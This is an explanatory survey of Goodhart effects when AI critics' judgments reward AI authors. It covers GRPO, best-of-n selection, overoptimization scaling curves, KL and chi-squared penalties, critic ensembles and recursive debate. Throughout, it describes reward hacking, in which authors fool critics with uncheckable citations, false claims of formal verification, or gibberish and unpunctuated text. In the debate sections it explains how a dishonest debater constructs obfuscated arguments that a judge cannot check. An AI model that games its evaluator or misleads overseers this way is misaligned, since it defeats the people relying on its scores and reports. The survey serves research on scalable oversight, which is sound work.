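# Goodhart effects when AI critics' judgments become the reward for AI authors

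## How a critic's judgment becomes a target

Developers of large language models often use one model to assess what another has written. The assessing model may mark a mathematical proof, look for bugs in a program, score a research paper or choose which of several answers a user will see. Its assessments cost far less than those of human experts, and developers can use them as training rewards or to decide which outputs to keep. The writing model may then learn to produce work that scores higher but is no more correct. This is a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics about what happens when measures become targets.

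*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek system in which one model writes proofs for olympiad problems and another marks them. The writing model is the *author* (papers also call it the generator or the policy). The marking model is a *critic*, a term for any model whose assessment of the author's output someone uses, whether that assessment is a score, a verdict or a written critique. DeepSeek's critic receives the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, or 0 for a fatal error or gap. A critic that returns only a mark is a *judge*.

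Neither model's output can establish whether the proof is right, so developers need a *gold measure*, the best available measure of real quality, which they keep out of training and use to check the critic. Mathematical experts provided this measure for DeepSeek's competition proofs. A *verifiable reward*, which a rule computes by matching a reference answer or running tests, would remove the need for a critic. But Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that many proof problems have no final answer to match.

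### Three routes from judgment to pressure

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the author's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a single problem, GRPO works as follows.

1. The author writes a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used 16 to train a small proof-writing model of 4 billion parameters.
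2. The critic scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits each update. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, holds the author near a reference model.

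Suppose four proofs score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. If the critic missed a gap in the first proof, the update still favours proofs like it as strongly as if it were sound. The effect is worse on hard problems. When 15 of 16 attempts score 0 and one flawed attempt scores 1, the flawed attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16. By contrast, *RePO* (2025) notes that when all answers in a group receive the same score, their advantages are zero and the group contributes no learning signal.

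KL divergence is also a common measure of *optimization pressure*, which is how far training or selection has moved the outputs from those of the starting author. Qu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their objective did not penalize the author for moving away from its starting point. The word "critic" causes confusion here because reinforcement learning has long used it for a network that estimates future reward, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does. GRPO drops that network but still needs something to score the answers.

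In best-of-n selection, the author writes n outputs and the system keeps the one the critic scores highest, without changing any weights. This only helps if the critic can rank candidates for the same problem, which overall accuracy does not guarantee. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four top marks makes the choice random, for an expected quality of about 0.74, even if its scores track quality well across the whole dataset. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound candidate from a set than at scoring single pairs.

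More candidates also give the critic more chances to accept a wrong output. If a critic accepts each wrong output with probability 20%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four wrong outputs is 59%. With 16, the chance is 97%.

The third route is repeated revision. The critic writes objections and the author revises in response until the critic approves or the budget runs out. DeepSeek's most compute-intensive search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critic analyses of each. Each round selects the 64 best proofs and eight analyses of each, giving priority to analyses that report faults, and the author writes a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks. A written objection gives the author far more information than a score does, and the author can remove the objection by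 repairing the step or by rewording it so that the critic misses the fault. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a study of essay revision, uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where the evaluator's scores rise while quality, as judged by users, stalls or drops.

Some systems use all three routes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA entry to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the system's three author models was trained by reinforcement learning on a critic's scores. The system revised proofs over as many as eight rounds and chose among the finalists for each problem by the mean of 48 judge scores. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system's own critics had estimated about 32, as did a jury of three models from other companies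 that graded the proofs after the contest. The whole discrepancy came from Problems 3 and 6, where the critics and the jury both scored the proofs higher than the official graders, who gave each proof one point.

### Goodhart's law and three outcomes

The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

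Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply Goodhart's law to trained models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write r* for the true quality of an output and r̃ for the proxy, the score that training uses, and call the difference r* − r̃ the *proxy gap*. A single score has to compress many qualities, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same mark. On their account, high scores go with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the AI author towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where high scores can stop indicating quality.

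The adage doesn't specify how quickly this happens, and with modest pressure and a good critic, the effect may be too small to matter. It helps to distinguish three outcomes.

- Approval and correctness rise together. In the run that Qu and colleagues report, the training reward and the scores on two proof benchmarks both increased. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judge-guided selection gained 7.8 points over a single response with four candidates and 17.2 points with forty, according to a separate model grader.
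- Approval rises while correctness stays flat. The title of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes this outcome, and its experiments with best-of-n on programming problems show that approval can outrun unit-test results without any training.
- Correctness rises and then falls while approval keeps climbing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this curve for best-of-n as the number of samples grows, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as a common trend.

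The same run can pass through more than one of these, so an experiment that stops early may capture only the good part. *Critic exploitation*, also called reward hacking or judge hacking, is a rise in critic approval without an equal rise in the gold measure. It can happen alongside real progress. For example, approval might rise by 30 points while correctness rises by 10.

### One hundred outputs

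Suppose an AI author writes 100 proofs, of which 30 are correct, and the critic accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The critic then accepts 38 proofs, of which 24 are correct, so filtering roughly doubles the share of correct proofs, from 30% to 63%.

Suppose the author now trains against the critic until its wrong proofs are accepted as often as its correct ones, while the number of correct proofs stays at 30. The critic then accepts 24 correct and 56 wrong proofs. Approval has risen from 38 to 80, but the author is no better at writing correct proofs. Only 30% of the accepted proofs are correct, and acceptance no longer carries any information about correctness. This is a *frozen critic*, one whose weights stay fixed while the author trains, so the rise in approval comes entirely from changes in the proofs.

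The arithmetic also shows why training might go this way. At the start, turning ten wrong proofs into correct ones adds six acceptances, and raising the acceptance rate of wrong proofs from 20% to about 29% earns the same reward. At the end, when both kinds of proof pass at 80%, replacing a wrong proof with a correct one adds nothing. Correctness could then fall without lowering the reward, which is how a flat outcome can turn into a declining one.

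The *capability gap*, the difference in skill between author and critic, may affect how easily the author can raise that acceptance rate. Researchers measure it by model size, task accuracy or the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Developers can also retrain the critic as the author changes. DeepSeek did this by alternating between training the author and training the critic, which is one form of *joint training*, in which developers update both models within the same process.

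### Measuring a critic

The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the critic accepts. In the example it rises from 20% to 80%. The share of accepted proofs that are correct also depends on how many proofs are wrong to begin with. On harder problems, where only 5 proofs in 100 are correct, the original critic would accept 4 correct and 19 wrong proofs, so only 17% of the accepted proofs would be correct even without any exploitation.

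A developer can usually lower the false-positive rate by rejecting more correct work. Moshkov and colleagues checked their critics on 300 proofs. A panel that required full marks from all 16 judgments accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 full marks raised the first rate to 17.0% and lowered the second to 59.4%. They kept the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search on a bad proof, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised. The truth labels came from the jury of outside models, and the sample contained extra high-scoring proofs, so the figures compare the rules but do not estimate general error rates. Even unanimous full marks did not guarantee correctness, since an explicit counterexample refuted one accepted proof that had received full marks in all 24 judgments from the three NVIDIA models.

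The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct output scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect critic has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC usually pools outputs from many problems, a critic with a high AUC can still be unable to rank answers to the same problem, as best-of-n requires.

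The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the truth. With TP and FP for accepted outputs that are correct and wrong, and TN and FN for rejected outputs that are wrong and correct,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the critic's verdicts have no relation to whether the outputs are correct. It is useful when correct outputs are rare. For example, a critic that rejected 99 of 100 proofs, including all five correct ones, would have an accuracy of 94% but an MCC slightly below zero.

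| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 30 | 30 |
| Accepted outputs | 38 | 80 |
| Correct share of accepted outputs | 63% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.57 | 0 |

A critic's accuracy therefore depends on the outputs it is measured on. A developer who reported an AUC of 0.80 for this critic before training would have been right at the time. To know whether the critic still works, the developer has to measure it again on the trained author's outputs.

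### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from assumptions about a critic's errors, including conditions under which more optimization eventually hurts, but not whether a real critic's errors satisfy those assumptions.

Experiments with an answer key come closest to observing exploitation directly. Researchers train the author on the critic's score, hold back the reference answers or unit tests, and compare the critic's score with the score from the key as optimization pressure increases. The key may still pass a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. Developers could also do without a critic on tasks that have a key, and authors may behave differently on tasks that lack one, such as an open-ended paper or a long proof.

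When a task has no answer key, researchers use human experts or other models as the gold standard. This lets them study the tasks that matter most for critics, but the results are less certain. A persuasive error may mislead the human expert as well as the critic. Other models can share the critic's mistakes, as they did on the two olympiad problems, so their agreement with the critic is weak evidence that no exploitation took place.

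Reports from working systems show what happens at full scale and under real pressure, but they seldom include a comparison run that isolates the critic's effect, and teams have more reason to publish successes than failures. Some of the reported results also measure the critic's approval rather than correctness. Shao and colleagues used their own final critic to decide which proofs were correct when they compared their AI author with two rival models on 91 in-house problems, and again when they measured the gains from repeated revision. Both results would look much the same if part of the gain came from exploiting the critic. Experts graded the competition proofs, so those scores, including 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, are evidence of correctness.

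## What theory predicts when an imperfect score is maximized

The effect of optimizing against a flawed critic depends on the kind of flaw. Random noise in the scores makes optimization less effective, but choosing higher-scoring outputs still improves average quality. Errors concentrated in unusual outputs can make further optimization harmful.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a goal and its proxy.

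*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a critic's score equals the true quality of a proof plus an independent random error. The top-scoring proof in a batch is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score. If quality and error are both normally distributed, each extra point of score predicts an extra Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)] points of quality. If the critic's errors vary as much as quality does, the expected improvement in quality is half the improvement in score. Any inexact measure has this problem, but in this model a higher score always predicts higher quality, so noise alone cannot produce a decline.

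*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a critic might learn from short proofs that longer ones are more complete, which stops being true at forty pages. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the critic learned a simplification that worked well enough on ordinary proofs. They also describe changes of regime, in which the relationship is different beyond some point. If a proof is too long for the critic to read in full, errors in the unread part don't lower its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

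*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a developer intervenes on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers may number their steps and also make fewer mistakes, so a critic may come to favour numbered proofs. Instructing the author to number its steps would raise its scores without reducing its mistakes.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. One version is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training an author on a critic's score creates a similar incentive. The author might learn to hide a false step behind a citation that the critic cannot look up, or to claim that a proof assistant has checked the result. These tricks may also make the proofs unlike those in the critic's training data, so the same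 failure can be both adversarial and extremal.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Their critics were reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter author against each small model and tracked the large model's score as the gold measure of quality.

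They let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting author, and R(d) the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β how quickly they erode. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting author.

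Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance of the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with height β exp(α/β − 1), and returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance.

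Gao and colleagues related d to the number of candidates, n, using the standard best-of-n formula, KL = log n − (n−1)/n. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and 16 candidates give about 1.84 nats. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is as follows:

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
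| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen candidates already secure 90% of the best possible gain, and it takes tens of thousands to lose a third of it.

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Halving β to 0.25 would move the peak to d = 20, because its distance grows exponentially with α/β, whereas in the best-of-n formula the same change only doubles the distance. A modest improvement in the critic could therefore let reinforcement learning run much further before quality falls, provided the formula still holds at such distances.

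### What changed the curves

Larger critics had smaller values of β under both methods, so the gains eroded more slowly. The best-of-n α also changed smoothly with critic size, while a single α fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. More training data also helped, although its effect on the coefficients was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size were barely better than chance. Showing a critic the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

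Gao and colleagues trained two AI authors, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same critic. The larger author started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between critic score and gold score. This suggests that a stronger author does not necessarily exploit a fixed critic faster, but the evidence comes from only two sizes of GPT-3-era model. More recent experiments use far more capable models and vary the strength of both the author and the critic.

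Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered their models too weak to manipulate a critic. They warned that the curves might break down once models could do so.

They also used the curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the critic. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a fresh critic before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that distances add, and it must fail for large k. Retraining recovers none of the loss from regressional Goodhart. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about repeated adaptation because the author and critic may develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

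One question from the experiment shows that the gold model was also imperfect. The system was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Using a critic with 12 million parameters to choose from 10 candidates, it answered "A sponge". With 100 candidates it chose an answer about a tornado, which the critic scored higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curves show how one reward model's scores change as answers are optimized against another, so they leave out any mistakes the two models share.

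### Measuring the pressure

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula is an upper bound and notes that many papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had treated it as exact. The formula is nearly exact when the critic gives each output a different score and every possible output is so unlikely that the n samples will almost certainly all differ, as with long proofs.

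The bound can be very loose. Beirami and colleagues give the example of an author with two equally likely outputs, one of which the critic prefers. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as candidates are added. Similarly, if a critic only passes or fails outputs and the system picks at random among those that pass, the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the share of the starting author's outputs that pass. For a critic that accepts 38 proofs in 100, that limit is 0.97 nats. With 16 candidates, the true divergence is 0.96 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

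KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Some changes to an author's outputs increase the KL divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the author's behaviour while increasing it only slightly.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

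Developers use a KL penalty to keep the author close to outputs on which the critic is reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting author. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty sometimes gives no protection. They treat the critic's score as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, which means that very large errors are rare but not negligibly rare.

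For example, suppose that the starting author's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, and that the highest scores are all errors. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If training makes them occur once in 100, the average score rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats because the other 99% of outputs are no different from before. If training instead makes scores above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. However large the penalty per nat, the author can keep this gain and make the total penalty negligible by favoring rare enough outputs, while true quality stays roughly where it started.

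This fails when the tail is light. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t), making scores above 1,000 occur once in 100 would take a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and choosing a more extreme threshold would not reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes quality grow without limit. They prove similar results for a system that keeps only outputs above a score threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless (the weak Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong version).

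The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They sampled tens of thousands of texts for two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and also searched for adversarial texts that the larger one would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found something worse. This catastrophic case cannot occur with a critic that marks from 0 to 1, as DeepSeek's does, because its score is bounded.

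That leaves the decline in the 2022 experiments unexplained. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality were not independent. They show how much this dependence matters using a critic that is right on average at every level of quality. Its scores are very noisy for middling outputs and exact for all others. A middling proof with a lucky error can then outscore an excellent one, and selecting for ever higher scores keeps favoring middling proofs. Light tails alone therefore don't make a critic safe to optimize against.

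### Proxies that correlate with quality at the start

A developer may know only that the critic was good on the starting author's outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) analyzes this case. It calls a score an *r-correlated proxy* if the score's correlation with true quality on the starting author's outputs is r, where r is above zero. On outputs that this author rarely writes, the score can be arbitrarily wrong. The paper counts training as reward hacking only if it leaves true quality below its starting level, so an author that gains a little quality and a lot of undeserved approval would not count.

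Let P be the rise in the score and G the rise in true quality, each measured in standard deviations of the starting author's outputs. Their main theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the starting author. This is another measure of how far the outputs have moved, but it reacts much more strongly than KL to outputs that have become far more likely. If the trained author is 1,000 times likelier to write a certain output, that output contributes to KL in proportion to log 1,000, about 7, and to χ² in proportion to 1,000.

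The bound applies to best-of-n, where χ² is (n−1)²/(2n−1) if no two outputs tie. For a critic with r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores on a given problem, choosing the best of 4 candidates raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.44. With 16 candidates the score rises by 1.77, but the guaranteed gain falls to 0.19, and with 32 the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. If quality rose linearly with the score, choosing from 16 candidates would raise it by 1.41. So even a correlation of 0.8 guarantees very little under strong selection, although the actual result may be much better.

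The theorem does not ensure that a developer can find an author with a positive guarantee, and computing the guarantee requires r, which requires a gold measure on the starting author's outputs. It does suggest penalizing χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a language model, with a larger reward model as the gold measure. The starting author scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best χ² penalty 16.9, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because stopping the unpenalized run early might also have avoided the collapse. Both the best penalty strength and the best stopping point are hard to find without a gold measure.

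### Ensembles of critics

Another possible defence is to train several critics and use their average score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An output that exploits one critic may not fool the others. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier studies as finding that such ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

Their measurements help explain why. They trained two reward models that differed only in the random order of the training data, and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary outputs, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise there. It was −0.70 on outputs from an author trained to exploit one of the models. Disagreement is thus useful for spotting extreme outputs but of little use for judging the ordinary ones that make up most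 of early training. It also cannot reveal an error that all the critics make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Critics with the same architecture and training data are especially likely to share errors.

Bukharin and colleagues found exploits by rewarding the author for outputs that one critic scored highly and another scored poorly. Each of the three leading reward models they tested had a different weakness. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to texts without punctuation. Human annotators judged that between 79% and 100% of the attacks had succeeded, meaning that the critic gave the worse response a higher score. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one of the two larger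 models did not work on the other. This suggests that an ensemble of different critics would catch more exploits than an ensemble of near-copies. These critics were exploitable despite their size, even though larger critics had degraded more slowly in the 2022 results.

### Critics with discrete blind spots

Most of these results concern scores on a continuous scale and errors that follow a smooth distribution. A language-model critic often gives only a pass or fail, or one of a few marks. Its errors may also be discrete. For example, it may judge most proofs well but accept anything that uses a certain trick.

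With a pass/fail critic, the chance that best-of-n chooses a correct output on any single problem levels off, as n grows, at the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It does not rise and then fall like the 2022 curve. Training with a KL penalty has the same limit in theory. The ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues give, multiplies the probability of every output with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of correct and wrong proofs among the accepted ones never changes.

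On harder problems, a larger share of the proofs a critic accepts are wrong, and a blind spot can make the difference extreme. Suppose the critic's only mistake is to accept wrong proofs that use a particular trick, and the author uses that trick in one output in 10,000 before training. On a problem where 30% of proofs are correct, the trick accounts for about one accepted proof in 3,000. On a problem where one proof in a million is correct, it accounts for 99% of them. The critic's scores could therefore correlate very well with quality across both problems, even though nearly all the proofs it rewards on the hard problem are wrong.

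Actual training can do worse than this limit, because it cannot adjust the probability of each output separately. An update that favours the trick on one problem also makes it more likely on others. If the author writes 16 proofs for each of 1,000 hard problems, it will use the trick about 1.6 times on average. Each time, the proof will probably be the only accepted one in its group, and GRPO will give it the largest possible advantage. The trick could then spread to easy problems that the author used to solve correctly, which would turn a plateau into a decline. When the decline starts would depend on how often the author happens to use the trick, which experiments with an answer key can measure, and on how readily training generalizes it. A correlation or KL divergence averaged over all outputs does not reveal either of these factors.

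## Arguments whose flaw no critic can locate

Training a better critic may fix a blind spot that a developer has discovered, but it does not help when an argument is wrong and no available critic can find the faulty step. Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, a method meant to let a weak judge check arguments far too long for it to read.

### Recursive debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. An author gives an answer, a critic argues against it, and a human or model judge decides who wins. In recursive debate, the dispute narrows with each round.

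1. The author splits its claim into subclaims that would together establish it.
2. The critic picks one subclaim to contest.
3. The author splits that subclaim, and the critic picks again.
4. Once the contested claim is simple enough, the judge checks it. The author wins if it is true, and the critic wins if it is false.

Suppose each claim splits into ten and the debate lasts six rounds. The full argument has a million basic steps, and the judge checks one. If the original claim is false, and the subclaims would establish it if they were all true, then at least one subclaim must be false. A critic that recognizes a false subclaim in every round will lead the judge to a basic step that is plainly wrong. If the original claim is true and the author splits it honestly, every basic step is true and the critic cannot win.

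*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic disputes what one function returns, then what a library call inside that function does, and finally whether the author's documentation matches the installed version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real models lack this, but researchers hoped they would have learned shortcuts that lead them towards an error without searching the whole argument.

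### The factoring example

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explain why they gave up hope that a critic could always locate the flaw in a bad argument. They describe *obfuscated arguments*, in which a few flawed steps make the conclusion wrong, but there are too many steps to search and neither debater knows where the flaws are. Arguments about factoring large numbers are a simple example.

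Suppose an author claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, but N is actually the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The author and the critic can both easily establish that the claim is false. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2^14, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test refines the same idea and is fast even for 600-digit numbers. But nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of a number like N with existing computers, and RSA encryption relies on this.

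Suppose a number N has exactly one factor between 2 and its square root. The author splits that range into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor, placing the boundaries so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them. One of the 1,000 claims is false, and the critic has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves into an interval where all the author's claims are true, and the author wins. If it guesses right, the author splits that interval into 1,000 smaller ones and the critic must guess again. Reaching a single number takes about 100 rounds, so a guessing critic wins about one debate in 10^300. A critic that could reliably do better would have a way to factor N.

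The author need not know the factors either. It only has to break an easy question into hard ones.

Barnes and Christiano use a version with two claims, that N has no factor below some number X and none above it. They don't expect this example to defeat debate. An honest critic could explain to the judge that the proof behind a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. Judges could learn to distrust arguments that rest on huge searches. Barnes and Christiano worry about obfuscated arguments that have no such recognizable feature.

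### How to build an obfuscated argument

The general method for such an argument starts with an answer that may be false. The AI author looks for a subclaim that would support the answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The author asserts the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends each of these two claims by the same method.

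Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that neither side can settle, such as that some digit of π that nobody has computed is even. The author asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose an AI author argues for a false claim F by asserting "A" and "if A then F", where A is an unsettled statement. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false. If A is false, it is the first. To defend "A", the author takes another unsettled statement B and asserts "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Splitting "if A then F" in the same way gives four claims in total. Exactly one is false, and each has a 1/4 chance of being that one. After ten rounds, counting the first split,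 there are 1,024 claims, each with a less than 0.1% chance of being the false one.

A correct argument with many necessary steps can look the same to a judge as an obfuscated one. A dishonest critic can claim that the correct argument has a flaw it cannot locate, which is what an honest critic would say of the obfuscated argument. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because almost any step it checks in the obfuscated argument will also be right.

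Random checks can separate sound arguments from flawed ones only if the argument is short or can survive some errors. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 60 at random. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, the judge has a 6% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 50 steps are wrong, the judge has at least a 95% chance of finding one of them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish much less than the 2018 proof suggested. They also think many important decisions do not rest on arguments short or robust enough to check this way.

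### Debates between people

Researchers discovered the problem in debates between people about physics questions. The first judges, recruited through the online platform Positly, made poor decisions, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

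At first, dishonest debaters could use simpler tactics, such as dodging questions or changing the meaning of a word partway through the debate. To stop this, the team required debaters to state explicit claims and objections, and let them cross-examine each other about earlier statements. With AI debaters, the critic would question a saved copy of the author that had not seen the rest of the debate. For human debaters, one proposed substitute was a teammate who had read only up to the original statement.

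If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will, 98% of the time, look more accurate than one who gives the honest figure. The team therefore also replaced simple wins with a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest figure earns a better average score.

None of these changes prevented obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. Their published examples concern an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the argument contained the mistake.

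The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument laid out. At the points where the judge would have to decide, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement.

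They also point out that an expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from working through many similar problems. Such an expert might find an opponent's approach to a problem suspicious but have no way to convince the judge.

These results show that people can write obfuscated arguments about ordinary scientific questions, but Barnes and Christiano report no win rates, so we can't tell how often such arguments succeed. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the team replied that it had not tested this systematically. A physicist who had not taken part might have found some of the flaws quickly.

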